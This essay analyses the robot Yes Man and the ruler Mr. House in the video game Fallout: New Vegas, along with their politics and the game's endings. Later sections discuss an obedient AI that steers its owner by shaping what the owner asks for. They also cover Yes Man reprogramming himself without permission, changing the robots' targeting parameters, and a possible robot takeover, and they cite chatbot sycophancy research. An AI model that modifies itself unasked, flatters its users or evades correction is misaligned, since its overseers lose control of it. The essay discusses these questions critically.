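# Yes Man, Mr. House and the machine minds of Fallout: New Vegas

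## The game, its factions and its machine minds

*Fallout: New Vegas* is a role-playing video game developed by Obsidian Entertainment and published by Bethesda Softworks in October 2010. Like the rest of the *Fallout* series, it is set in the United States after a nuclear war with China in 2077, in a world that keeps the look and manners of the 1950s. The player explores an open map of the Mojave Desert, fights, talks to people by picking lines from a menu, and eventually decides who will rule New Vegas, a city that grew out of the ruins of Las Vegas and is policed by robots. The player can win the city for its ruler, a recluse named Mr. House, or take it from him with the help of Yes Man, a robot that cannot refuse anyone. Players have argued since the game's release about whether Yes Man is safe to rely on and whether House deserves his power. The add-on Old World Blues started a further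 argument about whether it is acceptable to contain dangerous minds by lying to them.

Josh Sawyer directed the game and John Gonzalez led the writing. Bethesda gave them eighteen months, which is very little for a game of this size. Fans have since transcribed much of the dialogue on wikis such as Fallout Wiki and The Vault, so anyone can check a disputed line. In July 2026 Bethesda confirmed that a remaster is in development (Connolly, 2026, *Two Fallout Remasters Are Officially Confirmed*). *Obsidian's Fallout is REAL as Todd Howard offers praise, confirms Fallout 5* (Corden, 2026) reports that Obsidian will return to the series with a new game. The *Fallout* television series takes up the story fifteen years later, but according to Inverse it makes none of the game's endings official, so arguments about New Vegas can't be settled by appealing to an official ending.

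### The Courier and the war for the dam

The player's character is the Courier, whose name, face and past the player makes up. In 2281 the Courier is carrying a small package, the platinum chip, to the Strip, the walled row of casinos at the heart of New Vegas. Benny, who runs one of those casinos for House, ambushes the Courier near the town of Goodsprings. He takes the chip, shoots the Courier twice in the head and buries the Courier in a shallow grave. Victor, a robot with the face and voice of a cowboy, digs the Courier out, and the town doctor treats the wounds. The Courier spends the early part of the game hunting for Benny and then has to choose a side in a war.

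The factions are at war over Hoover Dam, which still generates electricity. The New California Republic (NCR), an expanding and partly corrupt democracy from the west, holds the dam. Caesar's Legion, a slave-holding army modelled on ancient Rome, is across the Colorado River. It has already lost one battle for the dam and is preparing for another.

House sits between them with a much smaller force and a favourable agreement with the NCR. Dennis Crocker, the NCR's ambassador, explains the agreement's history to the Courier in dialogue transcribed by Fallout Wiki. When the NCR's army arrived to occupy the dam in 2274, it found tribesmen and robots that House had sent there. He offered to hand over the dam on terms. The NCR got bases at the dam and the old airport, and the right to send 95% of the power home, with the other 5% going to the Strip. In return, it recognised House's sovereignty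 over the Strip and promised not to stop its citizens, or its soldiers on leave, from visiting the casinos. House relies on those visitors for income. When asked about war with the NCR, he questions why he would want to fight "my best customers".

Both armies are too big for House's current robots, and the treaty protects him only while the NCR finds it convenient. He needs more force before the second battle, and the package the Courier was carrying was supposed to supply it.

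### How the robots are controlled

House's police and soldiers are Securitrons, armed robots that balance on a single wheel and show a cartoon policeman on a screen in place of a face. One alone is not very frightening. Benny recalls that his tribe "junked" the first one it met "in a minute flat", but listened when twenty came the next day.

The Securitrons can act as an army because they are networked to House's mainframe in the Lucky 38, a casino tower that nobody but House had been inside for two centuries. Every Securitron sends the mainframe a constant stream of data, including what kind of damage the robot takes. House used this data to work out roughly where the Brotherhood of Steel, a hidden group of soldiers, had its base, after energy weapons destroyed five of his robots in the same area. The mainframe also sends orders to the robots, which gives whoever runs it what Yes Man calls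 "direct tactical control of dozens of Securitrons at vast distances". According to Emily Ortal, the technician who worked on Yes Man, House also uses the network to fry any "rogue" unit he detects.

House says that Goodsprings is too far away for him to control a robot there reliably, and that he can only exchange packets of data with it. He gives this as the reason Victor did not save the Courier. Victor's combat software predicted that one Securitron would lose to Benny's gang, so he held back, alerted House, and went in on House's instruction after the gang had left.

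The chip is a data store in a proprietary format. House had it printed in Sunnyvale, California, on 22 October 2077 for delivery the next day, but the bombs fell before it arrived. He spent decades paying salvagers to look for it. The Securitrons' main weapons are missile and grenade launchers, but their original software, the Mark I operating system, has no drivers for them, so the robots have been unable to fire them for two hundred years. The chip holds Mark II, which switches on the launchers and a self-repair system. House says the upgrade increases each robot's combat effectiveness by 235%, which would make it worth more than three of the old kind. The Mark II robots are also stronger in the game's statistics. Fallout Wiki lists 120 hit points for an ordinary Mark I and 400 for the Mark II robots that fight at the dam.

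Only two places on Earth have the hardware to read the chip, according to the fan encyclopedia Fallout中文維基, which draws on House's and Yes Man's dialogue. They are the Lucky 38 and a bunker under Fortification Hill, where House stored hundreds of Securitrons before the war. Caesar's main camp is on top of the bunker. The Legion has failed to drill, pry or blast its way in and does not know what is there.

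The chip opens the bunker door. Inside, House can talk to the Courier from a screen but cannot operate anything, not even the security robots, which will attack. So someone has to carry the chip to a console at the far end of the building. There the Courier can upgrade the army for House, upgrade it for Yes Man's plan, or wreck the generators and bury the army, as Caesar asks.

The Lucky 38's reactor has been off since the war, according to the separate Fallout Wiki's page on House. The Courier therefore fits an override module at the El Dorado substation, which NCR soldiers guard, to give the tower enough power to broadcast the robots' upgrade. A second override, at Hoover Dam during the battle, sends power to the bunker and lets the robots out. Gamer Guides' *Powering Up*, a walkthrough of the route with Yes Man, mentions that the Courier could instead destroy the dam's generators at this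 stage, so that nobody has a reason to fight over it. The walkthrough reasonably calls this silly, since the dam is the most important machine in the land the Courier is about to rule.

Without the chip, the mainframe commands only a few dozen under-armed police robots, and the chip is useless without the mainframe, as Benny discovered when he could not find a computer it would fit. Together they command the strongest army in the region. House guards against theft by locking his tower and burning out intruders on the network. The Securitrons have no loyalty to him as a person, so they would go on obeying if someone removed him and put another mind in the mainframe. Benny planned to do this, and the Courier can take over his plan.

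The chip nearly had a bigger part in the plot. An unfinished script left in the game's files tracks it passing between House, the Legion, the NCR and a medical charity called the Followers of the Apocalypse. Sawyer later explained that for a while the main plot revolved around the chip changing hands, and that he asked Gonzalez to rework the second half because it "didn't focus enough on the factions and their interests in the war". In the released game, the chip determines how strong the robots are, and the player decides who should have them.

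### Programs, a man and some brains

Only some of the strange minds in this story are AIs, although people commonly use the term for all of them. *From Deep Blue to Blade Runner* (2017), a scholarly article on the *Fallout* series, defines AI in a deliberately loose way, as machines and computer systems that do what usually requires human intelligence. The article covers the four main games, not *New Vegas*, but its definition is still a useful test.

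Yes Man and Victor are both programs that run on Securitrons, and neither depends on any particular one. Victor tells the Courier that he can move from robot to robot with a snap of the fingers, but "Just don't ask me how I do it, because I don't know!" Nerdist's *What Is FALLOUT’s Victor Securitron?* attributes his folksy manner and unusual independence to House's need to watch areas outside the city, where direct control fails. Yes Man knows more about his own workings. He was an ordinary Securitron until Benny had him reprogrammed, and the network now stores a fresh copy of his mind several times a day and whenever something threatens him. "There's a little bit of me in every Securitron out on the Strip," he says, apologising to a Courier who wants revenge. If his robot is destroyed, he downloads into another.

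House fails the test because he is human, though he speaks through a computer, appears as a still portrait on a giant green screen, and has apparently been alive for 261 years. The Vault's *Robert Edwin House* quotes him telling the Courier, "I'm flesh and blood, not silicon." His withered body lies in a life-support chamber in the Lucky 38, with his brain wired to the mainframe. The Courier can break in, open the chamber and see him. This exposes him to the outside air, which will kill him within a year, and he has no backup.

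The television series has made this less clear. Nerdist's *Fallout Season 2 Ending, Explained* describes how House ends up in a Pip-Boy, the wrist computer that *Fallout* heroes wear, and then reappears on his old screen. CinemaBlend's *As Fallout Season 2 Wraps Up, I Still Have One Big Question* asks whether he has uploaded his consciousness. He may have in the show, but that is a later story by other writers and isn't evidence about House in the 2010 game.

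The Think Tank, the scientists of the add-on Old World Blues, are human brains that machines have kept alive in floating robot bodies. They live at Big MT, a pre-war weapons and research site also called the Big Empty, where the Courier is taken after being abducted. One of them, Doctor 0, hated House and tried to build a better Securitron. The only working robot he produced was Muggy, who is tiny and desperately needs to collect coffee cups. Although Doctor 0 is a person and Muggy is a program, both appear on screen as talking machines.

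The series has a tradition of computers that become self-aware, the best known being the ZAX mainframes. The ZAX in the first *Fallout* plays chess, claims to be capable of "learning, independent thought, and creativity", and reasons that it has something like a soul. House's mainframe is not a ZAX. Fallout Wiki lists ZAX machines in *Fallout*, *Fallout 3* and a cancelled sequel, but none in New Vegas.

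It matters that House is a man and Yes Man is a program, mainly because people draw lessons from these characters. House's vanity and appetite for control formed before he had a mainframe. If his rule goes badly, that is evidence against giving one person an army that always obeys, but little evidence of what an artificial mind would do in his place. Another person programmed Yes Man's good humour and could presumably remove it. The player's options differ too. The player can bargain with House or kill him permanently, but Yes Man returns shortly after being shot.

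### Four endings and a rule about gray

The story closes with a slide show, narrated by the actor Ron Perlman. There are four main outcomes:

- **NCR:** the Republic beats the Legion at the dam a second time and annexes the Strip and many of the towns around it.
- **Caesar's Legion:** the Legion drives the NCR out of New Vegas and enslaves much of the population.
- **Mr. House:** the Securitrons push both armies out, and House goes on running a city whose streets are "orderly, efficient, cold".
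- **Independent:** the Courier removes House, expels both armies with Yes Man's help, and New Vegas belongs to no outside power.

The independent ending varies with what the player has done. In one version, the few robots left on the Strip cannot cope and "Anarchy ruled the streets". In the other, part of the larger robot army goes to the Strip and restores order with little loss of life. Yet The Vault records only one slide for the Followers of the Apocalypse after independence, provided they survive as an organisation, and in it they find the city more unstable and violent than before. The narration can therefore be quoted to support either the view that the Courier freed New Vegas or the view that the Courier wrecked it.

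House's ending is similar. Perlman's description of House's victory changes with the Courier's karma, the game's running score of good and bad deeds. If the Courier has been kind, House keeps the city "stable and secure for future generations". If the Courier's record is mixed, the city is "stable, if not free". A cruel Courier has given House "complete control over New Vegas and everyone in it". House and the robots are the same in all three versions. Critics have described House less carefully. Kill Screen's *When Obsidian got Fallout very, very right* calls him "a madman in a casket".

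In PC Gamer's *Fallout: New Vegas lead writer 'loved writing' Yes Man*, Gonzalez recalls that Sawyer ruled out a story of good against evil at the beginning of the project, telling the team, "We're doing everything in shades of gray." Gonzalez gives the NCR as his example. He says players take it for the good guys because it resembles the United States, and then notice that it is corrupt and grabbing land. Sawyer said on a podcast, as PC Gamer reported, that he wanted factions whose members disagree with one another, so the NCR includes virtuous people, well-meaning people who do harm, and some who are simply petty.

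The factions may be morally gray, but they are not morally equal. In the same conversation, Sawyer grants Caesar a certain intellect but calls the beliefs of most of the Legion's rank and file "really repulsive and abhorrent". Players are divided mainly over the other three outcomes, and in two of those, robots control the streets.

Sawyer's second rule was that a player had to be able to finish the game after killing everyone they met, or after killing nobody at all. Gonzalez wondered who would be left to hand out the main quest if someone murdered House, assassinated Caesar and blew up the NCR's people on the Strip. He created Yes Man, a robot that the player could not kill and that is so eager to please that it apologises for being shot.

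## Yes Man: obedient tool or machine about to take control

Fandom's *Yes Man*, a fan wiki page about the character, includes dialogue in which Benny explains how he turned a patrolling Securitron into Yes Man. He "gave him a mickey in the shape of pulse grenade", a weapon that knocks out electronics, then pulled out some wires and dragged the robot up to a workshop next to his suite in the Tops casino. He needed help to rewrite its personality. Emily Ortal, a technician with the Followers of the Apocalypse, did this in exchange for a chance to examine the robot, because she wanted to learn House's secrets. Yes Man says the aim was "To be nice! Very, very nice!"

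In practice, being nice means that he cannot refuse an order or withhold an answer, whoever is asking. Benny reconnected him to House's network and used him as a spy. Yes Man can read House's encrypted messages, and he learned that in the past year alone House had spent 812,545 caps (the bottle caps used as money in the Mojave) on salvage teams looking for the platinum chip. He also learned that House had hired seven couriers, that six of them were carrying junk, and which routes they would take, so he could tell Benny where to wait for the one with the chip.

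Emily programmed Yes Man without any check on who was giving the orders. Benny's only protection was that nobody else knew the robot was there, and he lost it once somebody came through the hole in his wall. If the Courier asks, Yes Man explains the whole plan. Benny planned to get rid of House and install Yes Man on the Lucky 38's mainframe, which would give him control of every Securitron on the Strip. He would then take the chip to Fortification Hill, seize whatever House was hiding there, and use it to take the city and the dam.

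Yes Man offers the Courier the same plan with Benny left out. If the Courier asks how House might "suffer an accident", he says the chip is the key to "overriding and exploiting Mr. House's defenses", then apologises for the word "exploiting". When the Courier confronts him about the robot, Benny can only complain, "You really weren't supposed to talk to him". Yes Man was never loyal to Benny, so this isn't much of a betrayal. He isn't loyal to the Courier either, and would presumably help the next visitor in the same way.

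Yes Man is also proud of his part in the ambush: "Pretty smart, huh?" When the Courier claims to be the victim, he replies, "Hahaha! I know that's not true, because you still have a head!" He is sorry once he realises the claim is true.

### A quest giver who survives everything

To accommodate players who kill everyone, Gonzalez created a quest giver who always comes back. PC Gamer compares this with two older role-playing games, *Morrowind*, where killing an essential character makes the main quest impossible to finish, and *Oblivion*, where essential characters cannot die. In *New Vegas*, the player can kill the quest giver and still finish the main quest.

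Shamus's *Spoiler Warning S5E36* (2011), a blog post accompanying a video playthrough, asked readers which endings they had chosen. One commenter, Neil D, described playing a Courier who wore a hockey mask and killed and ate everyone she met. Eventually he could proceed only by talking to Yes Man, whom he had already killed a dozen or so times. Another commenter, krellen, had reached the independent ending by accident after closing off all the others.

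Gonzalez told PC Gamer that the Yes Man questline "may have been a mistake", since it offers a way to finish "without getting your hands dirty". He thinks that players come to understand the NCR and Caesar better by having to choose between them, and that Yes Man "releases some of the moral pressure from the game".

The route was popular. In June 2011 krellen gave the share of players on Steam, the PC game store, who had earned the achievement for each ending: 17% for independence, 11.5% for the NCR, 7.5% for House and 3.5% for Caesar. One commenter who chose independence expressed roughly the attitude Gonzalez was worried about, saying of the factions, "I don't trust any of those assholes."

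But I think "without getting your hands dirty" is too generous to the Courier, who still has to kill or disable House and decide which local tribes to spare. Gonzalez admits he hasn't looked at the quests in detail for a while. The player does avoid having to answer for somebody else's government.

### Advice from a robot that has to agree

Yes Man does have opinions. According to The Vault's *Yes Man*, he dislikes the Great Khans, the gang that helped Benny with the ambush, though his programming only lets him express this passive-aggressively. He also hates repeating himself. If the Courier asks about the Fort a second time after Yes Man has moved into the mainframe, he hands over a printout admitting he feels "self-conscious" and signed "Love, Yes Man." He looks forward to installing himself in the tower, saying, "I'm going to help you accomplish so much, whether I want to or not!"

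Yes Man dissents most skilfully when the Courier remarks that the last thing Vegas needs is more robots. He agrees at once, since "you always know what you're talking about", then makes the case for the robots without contradicting the Courier. He muses that "a huge killer robot at your command" would only clutter things up, and that a lesser person might want such overwhelming force, but "where's the challenge in that?"

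He is just as accommodating about killing. He tells the Courier to get to know the tribes and leave alone any the Courier likes, but if a tribe is nasty or likely to cause trouble, "go ahead and exterminate it! It's whatever you want to do!" His plan for the dam is to wait until one army has beaten the other and then tell the weakened winner to leave, "Or the Securitrons will kill all of them, too!" Gonzalez says Yes Man "always wants you to just kill everybody, basically". This exaggerates slightly, since Yes Man also offers peaceful options, but he never gives a moral reason to prefer them.

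Yes Man will do the killing himself if asked. At the dam, he throws General Oliver, the NCR's commander, over the edge if the Courier suggests it. According to Fandom, the scene came from Charles Staples, the lead area designer, who saw that a colleague had written the suggestion as a line of dialogue and thought it would be good to show it happening. Yes Man's obedience makes him about as dangerous as whoever is talking to him, and perhaps a little more, because he will never object.

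Gonzalez calls him "this sycophant who engages in the ultimate unhealthy relationship with you". Researchers have now studied how sycophancy in real chatbots affects people. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study in *Science* that tested 11 AI systems. On average, the systems affirmed a user's actions 49% more often than other people did, including in cases of deception and illegal conduct. The researchers also had about 2,400 people discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot. Those who talked to an over-affirming chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they had been right and less willing to reconcile with the other person.

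In the study, a more neutral tone made no difference as long as the content stayed the same. If that carries over to Yes Man, "exterminate it" would be equally bad advice without his grin and exclamation marks. The comparison is limited, because people in the study trusted the flattering answers more, whereas Yes Man keeps reminding the Courier that he has no choice. His factual information is also good. For instance, he correctly guesses that the chip upgrades House's defences. He is unreliable mainly as a judge of whether the Courier should do something.

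Some players think his influence goes much further and that the Courier is really the puppet. In the comments on Shamus's *Spoiler Warning S5E54* (2011), Piflik called Yes Man "essentially an identical replacement of House" and said he had felt like the robot's "second in command". He wanted a version in which Yes Man answered questions but never handed out quests. Another commenter, Even, replied that he had always seen Yes Man that way. In his view, the plan was Benny's and Yes Man was only passing on what he knew.

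Piflik has a point about how the route feels, since the Courier visits many of the same places and throws many of the same switches as for House. But the Courier has much more freedom with Yes Man. House insists on the destruction of the Brotherhood of Steel, and a peaceful settlement between House and the Brotherhood survives only as an unused quest objective, according to The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about unused game material. Yes Man grumbles if the Courier ignores the Brotherhood, but he keeps helping. He keeps helping even if the Courier destroys the army under Fortification Hill, which would be odd behavior for a secret ruler.

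An undated post on Nexus Mods, a site where players share modifications, has a stranger version of the theory. The poster argues that House watches his network so closely that he would have noticed an independent AI on it, so a hidden team must control Yes Man while the Courier serves as a visible "marionette". A commenter answered that only Benny and Emily knew the robot existed. It is fair to ask how House, who destroys rogue machines, missed this one, but a hidden team doesn't explain it, because he would have had to miss the team as well.

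AI safety researchers make a more serious argument of this kind, though not about Yes Man. They call an AI corrigible if it lets its legitimate overseers correct it, change it or shut it down. The usual case for corrigibility is that people will make mistakes when they build AIs and will need to be able to fix them. The worry is about an AI that must obey unconditionally. If it has preferences and understands its owner well, it can get its way by influencing what the owner asks for, and nothing looks wrong because it never disobeys.

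The exchange about killer robots is a small example of how this could work. Yes Man can't refuse an order, but he can make the Courier want to give a different one. I doubt he does this as part of a plan, because he helped Benny as readily as he helps the Courier, and he lets the Courier make choices he plainly dislikes. But a Courier who relied on him for advice would find it hard to tell whether he had a plan.

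### The "assertive" speech

The argument about Yes Man's intentions rests mostly on his last conversation with the Courier, after the battle at the dam. He congratulates the Courier ("And I'm not just saying that because I have to!") and then mentions something he did not want to make a big deal about "until after we won". He has found "code snippets in one of Mr. House's databanks" that will let him reprogram his personality, "To be a little more assertive, basically!" He will seem to be offline for a while as he does this, but he tells the Courier not to worry, because "I've updated the Securitrons' targeting parameters, so they know what to do!" Then he says goodbye, and the game ends.

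On the benign reading, Yes Man is fixing an obvious security hole. The Courier got this far by walking up to Benny's robot and asking it questions. That robot now runs the mainframe, and anyone who got into the Lucky 38 could use him against the Courier in the same way. The most natural interpretation of his becoming more assertive is that he will now refuse orders from strangers. He announces the change in advance and leaves the city protected while he is away. The closing narration describes an independent New Vegas and no robot coup. The commenter on Nexus Mods adds that the writers had no reason to build up the independent ending for a whole game and then throw it away on "a generic rogue AI story".

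The best evidence for this reading is an answer Sawyer gave in 2012 on Formspring, a question-and-answer site. Someone had asked whether the speech was left over from when Obsidian was considering letting people play on after the ending. Sawyer said no and explained that Gonzalez wrote the lines "to assuage potential player fears that other people would manipulate Yes Man" when the Courier wasn't around. Obeying everybody suits the Courier during the game, but Sawyer called it "a liability" in a robot meant to help run New Vegas after the battle.

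Fan wikis go further than Sawyer did. The Vault states that "Only the Courier will be able to order him", and Fandom makes the same claim, citing Sawyer's answer. Sawyer said which fear the speech was meant to calm, but he didn't say whom Yes Man would obey afterwards. "Only the Courier" is a sensible guess, but a Yes Man who had learned to refuse strangers might have learned to refuse the Courier too.

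The takeover reading starts from the fact that nobody asked Yes Man to rewrite his mind. He has spent the game waiting for instructions, but he decides to do this on his own once both armies are out of the way. Until then he has kept his discovery of the code to himself. His programming obliges him to answer questions, but nobody knew to ask about it. The code comes from the files of Mr. House, who ruled the city alone for years. Yes Man has also changed whom or what the robots will shoot, without saying how, and if the Courier woke the army under the hill, he now has hundreds of them with missiles. The narration is also less reassuring than it first seems, because it reports that part of the army "was diverted to The Strip to keep order" without identifying who gave the command.

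Players have read it this way since at least June 2011, when Kelly commented under Shamus's earlier post that Yes Man was "obviously set to go murderous psycho robot in the future". Kotaku's *Cut Fallout* more cautiously takes the speech as a possible sign that he no longer wants to follow the player's commands, but concedes that his jolly manner allows a neutral interpretation.

New evidence prompted Kotaku's article. According to Hidden Palace's *A Mojave Thanksgiving*, two of Obsidian's old development kits turned up in a small game shop in Utah. They contained a version of the game from 21 July 2010, about a month before Obsidian finished it, and a group called Games' Past released it in November 2025. Modders found dozens of lines in it meant for play after the ending. In one, as Kotaku reports from a fan video, Yes Man announces his new assertive personality and, if the Courier reacts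 badly, tells them to "fuck off". In another, he talks about slaughtering the people of New Vegas and "using their blood and their skins" to "decorate the Securitrons", then shouts "Exterminate!"

These lines show that somebody at Obsidian wrote a hostile Yes Man, but it is less clear how seriously they meant him. Kotaku suggests that the second line could be a *Doctor Who* joke for Wild Wasteland, an optional setting that adds silly references to the game. Hidden Palace's notes on the build also list computer-generated placeholder voices, alternative takes and many lines that don't match their subtitles, so a line's presence does not mean that anyone had approved it. The Cutting Room Floor has found unused sad and angry faces for Yes Man, who only smiles in the released game, but nothing to show what they were for. PC Gamer's *Lost Fallout* sums up the restored dialogue by saying only that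 he "stops being quite so obsequious".

Obsidian cut Yes Man's lines when it dropped all play after the ending. Chris Avellone of Obsidian, quoted in GameBanshee's *Chris Avellone on Post-game Content*, blamed bugs, optimisation problems and the amount of work still to do. Sawyer said before release that continuing would "jeopardize the quality of the ending", as The Escapist reported. Neither of them mentioned second thoughts about Yes Man, so the cut is not evidence that Obsidian changed its mind about him.

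The lines seem to conflict with Sawyer's denial, because they show that Obsidian planned to follow up the speech after the ending, which is roughly what the questioner suspected. A goodbye in which Yes Man explains that he'll seem offline for a while would also be useful in a game that was about to continue. But Gonzalez could have written the speech to calm players' fears and still have expected to do more with it later. When the follow-up was dropped, the speech could stay because it still reassured players. Sawyer would then be right about why the speech is in the game, though his "No" would leave out part of its history.

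I think the benign reading is more likely what Obsidian intended in the released game. Sawyer's explanation on Formspring fits a real hole in the plot, and the hostile lines are not in the game. But the speech was a poor way to reassure players, because those who haven't read his explanation see an armed robot give himself a new personality just before the game ends.

### Obeying, checking and accepting correction

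Part of the disagreement comes from treating Yes Man's obedience as enough to decide whether he is safe. A safe assistant with an army would also need to check who was giving the orders and accept correction from the right people. Yes Man obeys completely and, until the end of the game, doesn't check who is giving the orders, which is how Benny lost control of him.

It is harder to say whether he accepts correction. At first he seems to, since a robot that obeys everybody will also obey somebody who wants to change him. His speech casts doubt on this even on the benign reading, in which he gives himself the check that Emily left out. Most Couriers would probably be glad of that check, but he finds the code, decides what to change and when, and tells the Courier only when everything is ready. An assistant who makes a welcome change to himself without permission may later make an unwelcome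 one.

The Courier might not be able to do anything about it. When Kelly raised the danger in 2011, another commenter, Zukhramm, replied that if the robot became too assertive, "I'll just shut him down." Kelly pointed out that this would mean losing the Securitrons, the only force keeping everyone else in check. Zukhramm asked why the Courier couldn't run them directly, as House had, and Raygereio asked whether he had a consciousness inside a computer. The game never settles this. Shooting Yes Man doesn't work, as Neil D found. The sensible time to add the missing check was before Yes Man went into the mainframe, with Emily doing the programming and the Courier deciding whom he should obey.

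In the wikis' version, Yes Man answers only to the Courier. Strangers could no longer misuse him, but the Courier still could, and nobody else could correct him. Players have still grown fond of him, and in 2026 someone published a chatbot training dataset on Hugging Face that borrows his name and his cheerful eagerness to help.

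## Mr. House: capable planner or unaccountable ruler

House commands the robots that Yes Man would inherit, and nobody can give him orders. He regards this independence as the main strength of his government and expects people to accept it because of what he achieved before and during the war, so it matters how good his record is.

### The forecast and the late chip

Robert House founded RobCo, the company that built the Securitrons, when he was 22. In dialogue transcribed in Fallout Wiki's *New Vegas*, he says that by 2065 he had concluded from his projections that a nuclear war within 15 years was "a mathematical certainty". He says he knew he couldn't save the world and didn't care to, but thought he could save Las Vegas. He fitted the Lucky 38 with missile defences and built himself a life-support machine.

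When the war came, 77 warheads were heading for Las Vegas and the surrounding area. House's mainframes worked out the disarm codes for 59 of them and transmitted the codes in time. Laser cannons on the casino's roof destroyed another nine. The last nine got through, but none hit the city. House calls this a "sub-optimal performance" and blames the missing platinum chip, which would have upgraded the missile defences as well as the robots.

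House's forecast of the war was impressive, but nothing in his dialogue in the game shows that he knew which week it would start. He says he predicted a war within 15 years, thought he had plenty of time, and turned out to be "20 hours short". The 20 hours refer to how late the chip was, not to the error in his forecast. (The figure is slightly odd, because House also says the chip was due on the afternoon of the day the bombs fell. Perhaps he is counting the time to install it.) The official game guide, which Fallout Wiki quotes, adds that the software had only just passed quality assurance, so the delivery date probably depended on when his engineers finished. People still often credit House with predicting the war almost to the day. Gonzalez told PC Gamer in 2025 that House had calculated the date "within a window of a few days" and was "a couple of days short" of getting the chip.

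House's rescue of Las Vegas also looks much worse in the guide, where he saves the buildings but hardly any of the people. The citizens came out to cheer his lasers and "then they died horribly" from fallout that blew in from outside the city.

House nearly died. His buggy software kept crashing, and he had to shut down the tower's reactor to prevent a meltdown. He says he fought power cuts and crashes for almost five years before he got an older version of the system running, and then spent decades in "a veritable coma". According to the guide, he woke in 2138. He stayed hidden for another 136 years, until his robots spotted NCR scouts at Hoover Dam.

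### How House runs the city

House needed a city quickly, and he needed people as well as robots to hold it. According to Fallout Wiki, he told the tribes living in the ruins that they could work for him, leave unharmed, or die. Three tribes agreed to work for him and became the casino families known as the Chairmen, the Omertas and the White Glove Society. The Daily Fandom reports that in Benny's tribe, the future Chairmen, Benny wanted to accept and a man named Bingo refused, so the two fought and Benny won.

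House says the Omertas used to invite travellers into their tents, drug them, and murder or enslave them. He turned them into casino operators with surprisingly little effort. They reminded him of the criminals Las Vegas used to attract, so he gave them stories and clothes to match, "and they ran with it." The White Gloves had been cannibals. Their contract requires them to give up what House calls their "dietary practices", and it also forbids him to reveal the tribe's old name.

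The families manage the casinos while the Securitrons police the street and collect House's share of other business. A street vendor says he had to register with a robot and must hand over half his takings every night. He adds that the robots "know if you're cheating". He still prefers the Strip to North Vegas because on the Strip he earns enough for food and "no one tries to kill me."

In a Formspring answer quoted on Fandom's page on House, Sawyer called House authoritarian on economic issues and "liberal" mainly about personal consumption and behaviour. House doesn't want to micromanage the families, but he won't let them become independent of him or feud with one another. He allows drinking, gambling and prostitution as long as they make money and cause no trouble.

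### House's case for himself

When the Courier asks whether he would be a dictator, House says, "I prefer the term 'autocrat.'" He says he would rule as a chief executive without a board of directors, and that anyone curious about "the fate of democracies" can look out of the window at the ruins. He says he has no interest in abusing people or legislating what they do in their private time, and he doesn't want anyone to worship him as "some kind of machine god messiah". He dismisses the NCR and the Legion as "regurgitations of the past".

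He offers a timetable instead. He calls the NCR "a society of customers" and expects its tourists' money to pay for everything. He promises to revive high-technology industry in 20 years, put people in orbit in 50, and in 100 send out colony ships to look for "planets unpolluted by the wrath and folly of a bygone generation". He also suggests he could start selling his life-extension technology after a decade or two of reconstruction.

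The best postwar evidence that House is a capable planner is his treaty with the NCR. He admits that its army could have beaten him, but he saw that it would lose hundreds of soldiers in an attack and be left exposed to the Legion: "They weren't afraid of me, they were afraid of Caesar". He got favourable terms with only a handful of under-armed robots, at a time when he was running out of emergency power and badly needed the dam's electricity.

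His victory also benefits people outside the Strip, where a drug-addicted gang called the Fiends terrorises the outskirts of the city. In a closing slide transcribed by The Vault, House's robots "eradicated the remaining Fiends entirely". In a slide that apparently belongs to the independent ending, the Fiends dominate those districts during the "anarchic months" after the battle.

### Freeside, the Kings and the Brotherhood

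The people of Freeside, the slum just outside the Strip's gate, get much less out of House's rule. According to the official guide, House had the tribes build a wall around both districts, then put up a second wall between them because he considered Freeside less important. He eventually decided it was useful as "a filter for undesirables" and withdrew all his robots from it. The King, who leads the gang that runs much of Freeside, says the tribes House passed over "were left to fight over the crumbs".

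*Rigged From the Start*, an essay on security and legitimacy in the game, argues that House's rule has the legitimacy of a protection racket, since people will put up with it only while it benefits them. It calls him "functionally indifferent to governance" and jokes that he pioneered watching everyone while doing nothing with the information. The comparison to a racket probably fits the experience of the vendor who pays half his income for safety, though Freeside gets no protection at all.

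House becomes less indifferent once he has won. If the Kings have made peace with the NCR, he accuses them of siding with a foreign invader and orders their removal, and the Securitrons kill them all. In another version, he sends robots into Freeside to increase his control, and the Kings die in the fighting that follows. He leaves them alone if they have been attacking NCR citizens and soldiers, because he takes this as proof of loyalty to New Vegas, even though he calls the NCR his best customers. His lack of interest in private lives therefore covers what people do in a casino but not a neighbourhood's choice of allies.

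Other communities fare better. House ignores the Boomers, a heavily armed group living at an old air base. He sends Victor back to Goodsprings as thanks to the town for helping the Courier, though Victor also watches it for him.

The order that loses House the most support comes before the battle, when he tells the Courier to wipe out the Brotherhood of Steel, soldiers who hoard pre-war technology in a bunker outside the city. His serious argument is that the Brotherhood collects weapons but leaves medical machines alone, and that its members will "never accept my using an army of robots to defend New Vegas". He thinks he could win that war but would prefer to avoid it by destroying them first. He also argues, much less convincingly, that they are "ridiculous" and go around pretending to be knights.

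The game's endings partly support House's view of the Brotherhood. If the Brotherhood survives into an independent New Vegas, it takes over a solar power plant and its patrols start seizing travellers' technology. But it can also make a truce with the NCR, get its salvaged armour back and help patrol the highways. The NCR had nearly destroyed the Brotherhood, so House is wrong if he thinks the Brotherhood cannot compromise with anyone. He might still be right that it would never tolerate him, since he has the kind of technology it wants to control.

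Sawyer explained that Obsidian cut a peaceful settlement with the Brotherhood because he and Gonzalez thought accepting one was out of character for House, and that the choice was more compelling without it. Gonzalez told PC Gamer that many players "fall away" from House at this point, because they believe they can work something out with the Brotherhood and House tells them, "No, you cannot." The order shows those players that even the Courier, House's most useful ally, cannot get him to reconsider.

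House occasionally changes his mind. After winning Vault 21, an underground shelter, in a gamble with its residents, he planned to fill the whole vault with concrete. One resident, Sarah Weintraub, persuaded him to spare the top floor, which is now her hotel. If he had refused, she would have had nobody else to appeal to.

### Whether his record supports a hundred-year plan

Players on the forum No Mutants Allowed argued about the space programme in the thread *Mr.House, NCR, Yus man, Or legion?*. One defender trusted House because he had built RobCo, kept himself alive for two centuries and stopped most of the missiles with unfinished software. The same player also credited him with the rockets of REPCONN, an aerospace company he owned. This last point is weak because a tour guide in the game says that RobCo bought REPCONN in late 2076, about a year before the war, when REPCONN had already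 been in business for more than two decades.

A sceptic in the thread asked why anyone would spend so much looking for new planets when the Earth is still habitable. Another complained that House "can't even fix problems IN HIS OWN CITY". The defender replied that House needed his money to find the chip. That might excuse his neglect of Freeside up to 2281, but once he has the chip and has won the war, he responds to Freeside's problems by sending in a column of armed robots.

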